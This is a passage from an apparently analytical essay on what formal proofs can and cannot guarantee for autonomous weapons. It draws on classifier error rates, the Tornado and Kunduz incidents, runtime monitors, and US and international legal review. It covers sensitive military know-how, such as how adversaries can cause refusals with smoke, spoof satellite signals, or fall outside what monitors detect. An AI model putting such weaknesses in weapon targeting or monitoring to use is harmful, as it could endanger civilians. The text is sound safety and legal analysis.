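| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single confusion matrix for all the images, as the earlier study did. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct figure for the dark. In effect, the pooled model picks the lighting at random at every step, whereas a real aircraft in the dark usually stays in the dark. The errors are again correlated, because a shared cause makes many labels wrong in a row, and averaging over all conditions hides this.

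Conditions other than darkness can have such an effect. In the same study, a simulated race car failed in 6.9% of runs on a track with four right-hand bends and in 33.8% of runs on an otherwise identical track with four left-hand bends.

Watson and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability of failure when conditions change in an unknown order. If the probability of failure in each stretch is at most ε, then over k stretches it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, provided that each stretch leaves the aircraft in a position from which the same ε applies to the next. With ε at 3%, the limit for ten stretches is about 26%. Using this limit doesn't require predicting when a cloud will pass, but it does require listing the possible conditions in advance and collecting images for each. That may be difficult for an army that doesn't know what the next town will look like in winter, after shelling,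 with many of its residents living in the street.

On a battlefield, all the numbers in the formula can change, as two more illustrative examples show. With 5 combatants among 1,000 people, the stricter classifier gives a civilian share of 33%. If dusk lowers t from 80% to 60% and raises f from 0.2% to 1%, the share rises to 77%. The share can also rise when t and f stay the same as in the tests. With 50 combatants among 1,000 people, it was 4.5%, but if 4,000 refugees arrive, it becomes about 20%. Testing the classifier on equal numbers of soldier and civilian pictures would not show this increase.

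The enemy's reaction is even harder to put into a table than the effect of cloud, because soldiers can adapt to the classifier. If they find out that it recognises helmets, they will take off their helmets. At first this only lowers t, and the attacker misses some targets. The attacker may then lower the threshold to find them again, which raises f and puts more civilians in danger.

One response is to keep measuring the classifier's error rates during use. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes SADEEPDECS, which checks at regular intervals whether the network's inputs have shifted and can update both the network and the controller while the robot is working. To measure new error rates for a weapon, someone would have to establish who or what was really in the new images. During a war this may be possible for trucks but is often impossible for people,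 especially after a strike.

The proof that the drone follows its rules still holds after all these changes, but the probability of harm is valid only for the conditions in which the testers collected their pictures. Someone reading a certificate that lists both results could easily overlook the difference.

### The loss of a Tornado in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's official inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

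The Patriot's software identified targets by programmed criteria, such as flight profile, rather than with a learned classifier. These criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado began to match them when it started its descent, and the radar display then showed it as a missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

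The inquiry found that the crew had complied with the ROE for such missiles. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation came to the same conclusion. Engineers could have correctly proved beforehand that the battery never fires in self-defence unless the system reports an incoming missile, and the battery would still have shot down the Tornado.

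The lack of a friendly identification also contributed to the accident. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers radio queries from their own side, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery queried the Tornado, but the aircraft's broken transponder did not reply. The Patriot's criteria counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, which helped to make the aircraft a target. The inquiry concluded that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the attack.

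More queries in that mode probably would not have helped either. Ground crew had tested the transponder successfully before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. If so, ten unanswered queries would have been no better evidence than one. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted mode that all the coalition's aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry counted the missing codes among the causes, although a power failure might have disabled both modes.

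The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A second look at a different part of the flight would have been partly independent of the first, unlike a second query to a dead transponder. But waiting is dangerous when the missile is real, and crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

The war also provides a real base rate. A report on the Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how people work with the system, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were successful attacks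 on missiles, and the other two destroyed the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its pilot also died.

Treat each flight as one object, and the formula gives

f = 2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%

civilian share, here the friendly share = 2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

The same two shootdowns give an error rate of one in 20,500 flights, which looks excellent, or almost one in five engagements, which looks terrible. The per-flight rate is rough, since one aircraft could pass many batteries. The Defense Science Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per observation was probably lower still. The 18% is also very uncertain, because there were only 11 engagements. A standard 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

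Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the operators' training did not cover it. The operators therefore relied on the system's labels without knowing how accurate they were.

The Tornado case shows that an engagement can satisfy the ROE at every step and still destroy the wrong target because an identification was wrong. It is limited as evidence about autonomous weapons because people wrote the criteria and made the final decision. However, human decision-making does not always prevent such mistakes. In another incident in the same war, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that its side had mistaken for an enemy missile site.

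### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia in 2026

A Russian drone that apparently had no human operator during its flight killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The published evidence does not support using this case as a newer and clearer example.

Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, it was supposed to select its own target, most likely propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise. It crashed into a wall on the way and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it exploded near the petrol station.

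The immediate cause was therefore a failure to avoid an obstacle. None of these accounts reports that the software mistook anything for a propane tank. Neither a confusion matrix for propane tanks nor a rule about what the drone may attack would have covered this failure. The case is closer to that of the aircraft that left the taxiway, although nobody has published why the drone hit the wall.

Ukrainian officials, experts and investigators provided the evidence that the drone was autonomous. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas, the group of about six sent no radio signals, and investigators found small Nvidia computers containing unencrypted code and terrain images. This makes autonomy plausible, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. The newspaper's reporters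 photographed the computers from two other drones.

If the drone had missed the wall, correctly recognised a propane tank and hit it, people at the petrol station might still have died, even though the classifier had made no mistake. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and tanks at petrol stations. If they are right, the choice of target was wrong before the drone took off, and better recognition would only have made the attack more accurate.

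The case is already part of the debate about a treaty. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". That is a fair question about responsibility whether or not the software mislabelled its target. Until investigators publish what the software had recognised and why the drone hit the wall, the deaths cannot count as a documented case of a classifier error passing through correct rules.

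## Rules, inputs and monitors that depend less on the classifier

Many ROE concern the time, the place or an operator's permission, and a drone can get these from a clock, a navigation receiver or a radio. Luckcuck recommends using learned software only for the functions it suits, partly because this leaves fewer components that are hard to inspect. An army could begin in the same spirit by asking where each rule gets its input:

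| Rule | Source of the input | What a proof establishes | How the input can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release no more than two munitions | Counter | The program never gives a third release command | A restart sets the counter back to zero |
| Do not fire after 06:00 | Clock | It never fires when its clock shows a later time | The clock drifts, or someone sets the wrong time zone |
| Fire only inside the zone | Navigation receiver | It never fires when the computed aim point is outside the stored zone | The enemy sends false satellite signals, or a planner mistypes a corner of the zone |
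| Do not attack within 300 metres of a medical facility | Stored map | It never fires when the map shows a facility that close | The clinic has moved, or nobody ever mapped it |
| Fire only while an authorisation is in force | Signed message from a person | It never fires without a valid message | The person has the wrong target in mind, or a message withdrawing permission gets lost |
| Do not attack anything on the no-strike list | List of coordinates | It never fires when the coordinates it looks up are on the list | The list is old or missing, or the program looks up a different building |
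| Attack only military trucks | Learned recognition | It never fires without the label "military truck" | The label is false |
| Do not attack anyone who has surrendered | Learned recognition | It never fires while it has the label "surrendered" | The classifier misses the gesture |

A model checker would treat all eight rules in much the same way. The difference is in the last column, because engineers can put a limit on some of these errors and build it into the rule. Suppose that the measured distance between a truck and the clinic is never wrong by more than 25 metres. If the drone fires only when the measured distance is at least 325 metres, then

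true distance ≥ measured distance − 25 ≥ 300

and the drone obeys the order on the ground as well as in its own beliefs. (The truck's movement while the munition is in the air requires a further margin.) Nobody can add 25 metres to the label "combatant". A higher threshold changes how often the label is wrong, but it doesn't set a limit on how wrong it can be.

The limit on the distance error fails if the enemy falsifies the satellite signals, and it doesn't protect a clinic that is missing from the map. Brutzman and colleagues expect fewer such problems underwater, where charts show most seabed infrastructure and trawlers are easy to locate.

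The first six rules are also limited because none of them identifies a military target. A drone with only those rules could attack the food wholesaler's truck as soon as it entered the zone. A classifier or a person has to establish that a truck is military. If a person does this by giving the drone the coordinates of a specific truck, the proof covers much more of what matters, but the drone no longer selects its own targets and hardly counts as an autonomous weapon.

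### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a trauma hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in the Afghan city of Kunduz. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*, the crew observed the building for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds over half an hour. Forty-two people died. The US military's investigation found that neither the crew nor the troops on the ground ever knew they were attacking a medical facility.

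The Kunduz hospital was on the American no-strike list. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the crew did not have the list because their aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early. Hospital Management quotes the investigation's finding that the no-strike designations would have shown the crew where the hospital was. A communications system failed on the way, so several headquarters could not send the crew updates.

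Having the list might not have been enough. The crew believed they were looking at an Afghan intelligence compound that the Taliban had taken over. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016), that compound was some 400 metres away. Anyone who looked it up on the list would presumably have found no entry and gone ahead.

A decision layer could make the same mistake or avoid it, depending on what the programmer tells it to look up:

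fire → ¬listed(believed target)

fire → ¬listed(aim point)

A model checker can prove either formula about a suitable program. At Kunduz, the first would have been true and the second false, because the guns were pointing at the hospital, whatever the crew believed. The second check was possible that night. The Washington Times (2015) reports that the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to the American base at Bagram, where nobody compared them with the list. A program that makes this comparison can help when people have the wrong building in mind, which a correct list alone cannot do. The program's aim point would still need to be accurate to within much less than 400 metres.

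The human authorisation failed in a similar way. According to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), the crew repeatedly asked the ground team to confirm the target. The air controller on the ground could not see the building the crew was looking at. In a decision layer, "authorised" would have been true even though the ground team meant a different building.

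Programmers can reduce this risk by tying each authorisation to a place. Daily Herald's *Afghan hospital said to be misidentified before being bombed* (2015) reports that the controller had passed the target's coordinates to the crew. The Albert Lea Tribune's article of the same title adds that the crew relied on a physical description of the compound, which led them to the wrong one. If the coordinates were right, a rule requiring the aim point to be within 50 metres of them would have blocked the attack. The crew also ignored an onboard calibration that located the right target, according to The Washington Times (2016), but software would at least have applied the check every time.

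### Giving predicates a third value

The crew at Kunduz had doubts, which a predicate that is either true or false can't represent. In the decision layers described so far, a clinic that the software fails to detect counts as no clinic. One remedy is to let each predicate be true, false or *unknown*, and to open the gate to the actuator only when the whole rule is true. The law's presumption of civilian status requires this caution about people, and the remedy extends it to every predicate.

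A common version, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, treats false as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "and" takes the smallest of its terms, and "or" takes the largest. The rule for the village mission is

permission = military_truck ∧ ¬near_medical ∧ ¬civilian_near

The property to prove is that the drone never fires while any of the three predicates is unknown. If near_medical is unknown, ¬near_medical is 1 − ½ = ½. Since "and" takes the smallest term, permission is at most ½, and the gate, which opens only at 1, stays closed. The same argument works for the other two predicates. Only one of the 27 possible combinations of values opens the gate.

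Rules with exceptions need a more general result, which is that a Kleene formula is true or false only if it would have that value however the unknowns turned out. This holds for a single predicate, and "not", "and" and "or" each preserve it, so it holds for every formula made from them. For example, the ban around clinics, with its exception for vehicles that are firing on friendly troops, is M ∧ ¬T, where M means that a medical facility is near and T means that the vehicle is firing on troops. If T is true and M is unknown, the formula is false and the drone may fire, which is correct because the order allows the attack whether or not there is a clinic. If M is true and T is unknown, the formula is unknown and the gate stays shut, so a doubtful exception doesn't lift the ban.

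Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, point out that Gwendolen treats a missing belief as false, so a third value requires two separate beliefs, near_medical and clear_of_medical. If the agent has neither, the answer is unknown. The plan that fires must then require clear_of_medical and the absence of near_medical, in case a fault produces both. The formula for the model checker becomes

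always (A fire → B clear_of_medical)

*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) describes earlier work that rewrites temporal formulas in much the same way, with separate markers for evidence that a statement is true and evidence that it is false. The extra value enlarges the search, but not alarmingly. With three values for each of its six inputs, the toy agent would have 2,187 states before firing instead of 192.

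The hard part is deciding when the software may record "false". Suppose that the drone looks for clinics with a camera, and that a two-valued program sets near_medical to true if any building within 300 metres scores at least 0.20 for "medical", and to false otherwise. A three-valued program uses the same test for "true". But it records "false" only if it has had a clear view of every building in the circle and each one scored below 0.02. In all the following cases, the truck has the label "military truck" and no civilian is near:

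| What happens | Is there a clinic? | Two values | Three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, and the clinic scores 0.60 | Yes | True, holds fire | True, holds fire |
| Smoke hides the clinic | Yes | False, **fires** | Unknown, holds fire |
| The detector crashes and delivers nothing | Yes | False, **fires** | Unknown, holds fire |
| Clear view, but the clinic is in a former shop and scores 0.01 | Yes | False, **fires** | False, **fires** |
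| Clear view of an ordinary shop, which scores 0.01 | No | False, fires | False, fires |
| Smoke hides an ordinary shop | No | False, fires | Unknown, holds fire |

The third value, "unknown", protects the clinic behind the smoke and the clinic that the crashed detector missed. It does not protect the clinic in the former shop, because the software gives that building a definite but wrong value. The proof still holds there, since no predicate is unknown when the drone fires. The surveyor with the tripod is also unprotected, because his score of 0.95 for "combatant" is well above any sensible limit for "unknown".

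The last row shows a drawback, since the drone refuses a lawful attack. If each of six inputs is unknown for 10% of lawful targets, independently of the others, the drone can attack only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of them. With 20 inputs, it can attack 12%. If fog makes all the inputs unknown for the same 10% of targets, the drone can still attack the other 90%, but the refusals may all happen on the same day. An enemy can also cause refusals deliberately by producing smoke.

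How much these refusals matter depends on the mission. A supply truck that gets through today may be on the road again tomorrow, but there is no later opportunity to stop a missile heading for a ship. A commander who finds the refusals intolerable could count a view as "clear" even when smoke covers a tenth of the circle. The drone would then fire more often, and the proof would still hold, because it doesn't cover how "unknown" is defined.

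An unknown predicate does not have to end the engagement, since the drone can move to get a better view or ask someone. In the design by Brutzman and colleagues, an underwater vehicle that meets a legal question, such as whether to follow an enemy submarine into a protected marine area, either returns to base or refers the question to a commander. Asking helps only if the person who answers has more information than the machine, and at Kunduz the crew asked people who could see less than the crew could.

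### Checking the model's assumptions during the mission

In runtime verification, a program called a monitor observes a system while it runs and compares what happens with a formal specification. A monitor can check the assumptions behind an earlier proof. Model checkers sometimes need such assumptions because trying every combination of perceptions can take too long. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) therefore let engineers write down which perceptions can occur together or in what order. Their software turns this description into both a simulated environment for AJPF and a monitor for the finished system.

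The assumptions save a lot of computation. For a car's cruise control, they reduced the search from 7,378 states to 2,947 and the time from about 12 minutes to four and a half. For a simulated Mars rover, AJPF finished in 51 seconds with the assumptions but ran out of memory without them.

The monitor records when the sensor software adds or removes a belief and when the agent performs an action. It raises an alarm when one of these events could not have happened at that point in the assumed environment. Ferrando and colleagues demonstrated this twice.

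In the cruise control example, they changed the agent so that it could no longer overrule the driver. To prove that the car brakes when it should, they then had to assume that drivers never accelerate in unsafe conditions. In the simulator, a driver who did so could cause a crash, and the monitor reported a violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. In the rover example, they had assumed that an order to open the mast always leads to the belief that the mast is open. When they made the mast fail, the monitor raised an alarm as the rover started its next action without that belief. If the rover had done nothing more, the monitor would have had no event to detect the failure from.

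Checking an event took about half a millisecond for the car and 0.68 milliseconds for the rover, which is fast enough for most decisions about firing. It is less clear what should happen after an alarm. In their 2018 paper, Ferrando and colleagues suggest giving control to a human or a failsafe system, and Luckcuck describes a vehicle that makes a safe stop. A drone could close the gate to its actuator, but this would sometimes be unnecessary. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a broken assumption does not always mean danger, and they leave distinguishing harmless violations from dangerous ones to later work.

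A monitor like this could help with one of the toy agent's remaining faults, which is that it could fire at a soldier whose surrender it perceived in one cycle but not in the next. If the engineers assume that a perceived surrender never disappears, they can prove that the fully repaired agent never fires after perceiving one. If the classifier then stops detecting the surrender during a mission, the agent drops the belief "surrendered", which violates the assumption and triggers an alarm. This saves the soldier only if the alarm blocks the shot instead of just being logged.

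The monitor raises no such alarm for the surveyor. The sensor software adds the belief "combatant" and the agent fires shortly afterwards, and both events are possible in the assumed environment because it contains combatants. The monitor checks only the record of these events, and an enemy soldier with the same labels would have produced the same record. It could therefore raise an alarm for the surveyor only if it also raised one for every such soldier.

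The original proof for the repaired toy agent is stronger because it covers every sequence of perceptions, but the trade-off is that a monitor of this kind has nothing to detect.

Other monitors examine the perception software itself. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose giving an agent a description of how each of its parts should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty. They call the problem "often harder" when a sensor reports at the right rate but the data are wrong. The agent may still detect the fault if it knows what form the data should take, but this would not help it tell a man with a tripod from a man with a rifle, because pictures of the two have the same form.

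*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) presents a way to find faulty modules in a perception system while it is running. On a drone, comparing modules could reveal that the camera detects a truck where the radar detects nothing. The comparison would be less useful if both sensors had the same weakness, such as difficulty telling a tripod from a rifle.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates the weakest assumption about a neural network's outputs that would make the rest of the system safe, then monitors the outputs for violations. This is promising for a vehicle, because its earlier positions limit where it can be now. But if a drone must never fire at a civilian, and the classifier could give a civilian any label, the only sufficient assumption about the labels alone is that they never lead to a shot. Enforcing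 that assumption would prevent the drone from ever firing.

Recent work deals more with missing or outdated evidence than with false labels. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) want to link monitors to the written argument that a robot is safe. A violated assumption or a confidence score below a set limit, such as 0.95, would reopen the claim that depends on it. For a weapon, this could stop an army from relying on a certificate after conditions have changed. So far they have carried out the design stage, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores, but not the monitoring.

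The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) treat uncertainty as a central theme of the field and explain that a monitor's verdict may be inconclusive, for example when a requirement says that something must eventually occur and the run has not ended. An unknown predicate is different because it may concern something that is already true or false.

Ancona and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2018 and 2021 papers with Ferrando, have extended their monitors to handle missing events. In their example, a Mars rover expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. If one does not arrive, the monitor calculates what it probably was. While the rover is acting on its own, the missing message is a routine signal with probability 0.9 and an order to stop with probability 0.03. However, the monitor assigns probability 1 to any event it has observed, so this method would not cast doubt on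 a false label that arrives on time.

A weapon should not assume that a lost message was the most likely one. If ten messages in a row were lost, and each had a 3% chance of being an order to stop, the chance that at least one was such an order would be about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). It would be safer for the weapon to treat its authority to fire as unknown and hold fire until the next message arrives.

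## What a proof of the rules is worth in a legal review

An army's lawyers should review the drone before the army uses it over the village. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state judges its own weapons, mostly in private, and no outside body has to agree. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its policy also requires legal reviews.

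A legal review of a rifle mostly covers the rifle and its ammunition. Reviewers determine whether a treaty bans the type (as one bans lasers designed to blind people), whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a soldier can direct it at a specific military objective. They consider its normal, expected use and need not foresee every misuse. Training, orders and courts deal with whether the soldier aims at the right person. An autonomous weapon does part of the soldier's work, so reviewers must also consider how it will select targets where the army expects to use it.

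A counterexample from a model checker can matter more in a legal review than a proof. In one counterexample, the original toy agent fires at a soldier although it believes he has surrendered. If that sequence of inputs could really occur, the weapon would break the law in that situation, and reviewers can refuse approval until somebody repairs the program. A proof for the repaired agent removes this reason to refuse, but it isn't enough for approval, because reviewers still need to know how often the drone will fail to notice a surrender.

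### What US policy requires

The latest confirmed version of the American requirements is the January 2023 text of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A brief search in December 2026 found no new version, but one may exist.

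Under that text, the drone over the village would count as autonomous, because an order to attack military trucks on a road specifies only a class of targets. It would be semi-autonomous if an operator picked out one particular convoy. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon like this before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces use it. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a base against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

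The directive requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software and realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. It does not require a mathematical proof, but one provision suits model checking fairly well. When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they must identify any new "operating states", and changes to the possible transitions between states may mean testing the whole system again. A model checker explores these states and transitions. Engineers could rerun it after every update and find out within minutes or hours whether the drone is still unable to fire after the operator withdraws authority.

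The directive also treats the two halves of the design differently. One official oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the weapon's non-AI parts, which presumably include a decision layer of explicit rules. Testers must show that the AI is robust according to its design requirements and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data.

The definitions matter most for judging what a proof is worth. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The surveyor's death would be one, even though the decision layer worked as designed. Developers have to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements "to acceptable levels", which by definition does not mean never engaging targets. That rules out the useless classifier that never outputs "combatant". The standard is a matter of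 probability, though it gives no figure, and a proof about the rules does not include the probability of a false label.

Combining Article 36 with the directive gives roughly this division of labour for the drone:

| Question for reviewers | What a proof of the decision layer adds | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban this type of weapon, or does it cause unnecessary suffering? | Nothing | The text of the treaties, and medical and ballistic evidence |
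| Does it stay within the permitted area and time? | Most of the answer | Limits on the errors of the receiver and the clock |
| Can the operator stop it? | It never fires after receiving the order to stop | Evidence that the order will arrive |
| Can the army direct it at military objectives? | It fires only at targets with the right label | Error rates in the expected conditions |
| Will it avoid excessive civilian harm? | It never exceeds the limit that someone has set | A judgement about whether that limit suits the attack |
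| Did the last update damage a safety feature? | A fresh proof covers the rules | New tests if the update changed the classifier |
| Will it withstand deception? | The rules hold for every modelled combination of inputs | Trials with decoys, jamming and false signals |

A proof can also remain valid after a change that may require a new approval. If an army retrains the classifier to recognise a new kind of truck, it can keep the proof, but the weapon may need a new senior review. The directive requires one when the algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from those the officials approved.

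The revised directive may shift the balance between caution and speed. The memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to apply rigorous testing and verification, with standard methods for both due within 120 days. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for a classifier. In a June letter, US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether a 90-day deadline leaves time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops by their own weapons. The second question is reasonable given the loss of the Tornado. Congress was working on its own rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path to final passage as uncertain.

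### When an attacker makes an honest mistake

The law of war allows for some mistakes by attackers. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered the devastation of northern Norway because he believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. They mostly did not, but an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948, though not of others. It found that he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary, given how the situation appeared to him at the time. Lawyers call this approach the Rendulic rule.

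Modern criminal law follows a similar idea. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if, because of it, the accused lacked the mental state the crime requires. A soldier who sincerely believes a surveyor is an enemy does not intend to attack a civilian. But sincerity isn't always enough. In the Galić case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, with the information available, that the person is a combatant. It also held that recklessness can be enough for guilt.

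An attack can also break the law without being a crime. American investigators found that some of those involved in the Kunduz attack had violated the ROE and the law of war, but did not call this a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies even to attackers who sincerely believe it is lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether a *state* breaks the law if its soldiers took every feasible precaution but still made a reasonable mistake.

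This reasoning does not apply directly to the drone, even though the drone acted correctly on its "belief" that the surveyor was a combatant. That "belief" was a stored predicate, which a court cannot try or assess for sincerity, so it is hard to call his death the drone's honest and reasonable mistake. The commander who activated the drone does have beliefs, but she may have been asleep when it fired, and she had none about the surveyor. She believed something more general, that for the next few hours, on this road, the drone would attack combatants and hardly anybody else.

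So her general belief has to be honest and reasonable. A court judging a soldier would consider what he saw: the distance, the light, the long object on the man's shoulder. The commander saw none of this, so her reasons have to come from before the launch, such as test results from similar terrain, reports of who was using the road, and the limits she set on time and area. A proof of the decision layer also counts, because it gives her more grounds to expect the drone to respect a correct label. But it would do little to explain to a judge why she thought the labels were correct.

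Known error rates further complicate the comparison. A soldier who shoots the surveyor believes he has identified his target correctly, whereas the commander may know from the confusion matrix that some of the people the drone attacks will be civilians, though not which ones. Suppose each strike has a 4.5% chance of hitting a civilian, as with the stricter of the two illustrative classifiers, and she authorises 20 strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits a civilian is about 60% (1 − 0.955²⁰), so she could hardly claim that such a hit was unexpected.

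This doesn't make the attack unlawful by itself. Every air force knows from experience that its pilots will sometimes hit the wrong people, and the law still allows them to fly. But the rate has to matter, because Additional Protocol I forbids attacks by a method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. If four out of five strikes hit civilians, as in the scene with 5 combatants among 1,000 people, it is hard to see how the commander is directing the drone at combatants. If one in 10,000 does, she is in much the same position as the air force. It is unclear where the line falls between these cases, and the treaty gives no number.

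An army also cannot protect itself by not testing its classifier. Testing before a mission is nearly always feasible, so an army that skipped it would struggle to show that its trust in the classifier was reasonable.

Drones with the same classifier will also tend to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas one soldier may not repeat another's mistake of taking a tripod for a rifle. Once the army has learned how the surveyor died, its commanders should know that the classifier can make this mistake, and the excuse becomes weaker with each further death. The proof would not help them, and it would even remove one possible defence, that the rule software had malfunctioned, since the engineers had shown in advance that a false label could lead to a shot.

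### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often justify a system with an assurance case. This is a structured argument that starts with a general claim, such as "this reactor is acceptably safe", and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence that somebody can inspect. Reviewers can then challenge a particular claim instead of accepting or rejecting all the test reports as a whole.

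An assurance case for the village mission might start with the claim that the drone will comply with the law and its orders, and divide it like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The formulas mean what the law and the orders mean | Lawyers' review of the rules and of test scenarios | A case that nobody thought of |
| The decision layer obeys the formulas for every sequence of inputs | Model-checking proof | An input missing from the model |
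| The drone runs the program that the engineers checked | Signed software, tests of the interpreter | A fault in the checker or the interpreter |
| Nothing else can release a munition | Inspection of the wiring and the other software | A route that the inspectors missed |
| The labels are accurate enough | Field tests | Conditions that differ from the tests |
| The commander stays within the tested conditions | Training, limits in the orders | Changes in the village since the last report |
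| The expected civilian harm is not excessive | The commander's assessment | The assessment itself |

The model-checking proof supports only the second claim. The others need different evidence, and better model checking would do little for most of them.

A proof strengthens the whole argument more when reviewers had less confidence in the program beforehand. Suppose, somewhat artificially, that reviewers are 95% confident in each of the seven claims and that the claims are independent. Their confidence that all seven are true is then about 70% (0.95⁷). A proof that makes them certain of the second claim raises this to only 74%. But if they had been only 50% confident in the program, because it was complicated and had already failed in simulation, the proof would double their overall confidence from 37% to 74%. The proof is therefore most useful where the rules are hardest to check by eye,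 and it adds very little for three predicates and one line of logic.

An assurance case, like a model checker, does not show what its builders left out. If nobody had thought of the claim that nothing else can release a munition, the other six claims would look complete.

### Scoring a weapon's readiness

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, and three colleagues, including Wagner, want to turn such an argument into a score. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes their work, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded. Two of the four work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The paper is undated, but they probably wrote it in or after October 2024. Its newest dated reference is from May 2024, and the contract number appears to belong to the US fiscal year that began that October.

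The "ethics knowledge graph" is an assurance case whose top claim is that the weapon acts ethically. Since nobody can prove this directly, the graph divides it into five claims, one for each of the Defense Department's principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It divides these further until it reaches claims that observations of the weapon can support.

From the graph, the team wants to derive Autonomy Readiness Levels. For each principle, a weapon gets a number for legal compliance. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. An optional letter records something beyond the law. An A, for instance, stands for Walzer's principle of double intention, which the governor also follows. (The letter C is for "jus ad bellum",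 the justice of going to war. The paper's earlier list of concerns suggests that they meant "jus post bellum", which deals with the aftermath.)

The levels depend on three things:

1. *Ethical difficulty* describes the mission. The team scores it once, in advance.
2. *Ethical capability* describes the weapon. The team also scores this in advance, from documents about its design, testing and verification.
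3. *Ethical activity* is how the weapon behaves in simulation. Software generates many variants of the mission, and the score can differ from one variant to the next.

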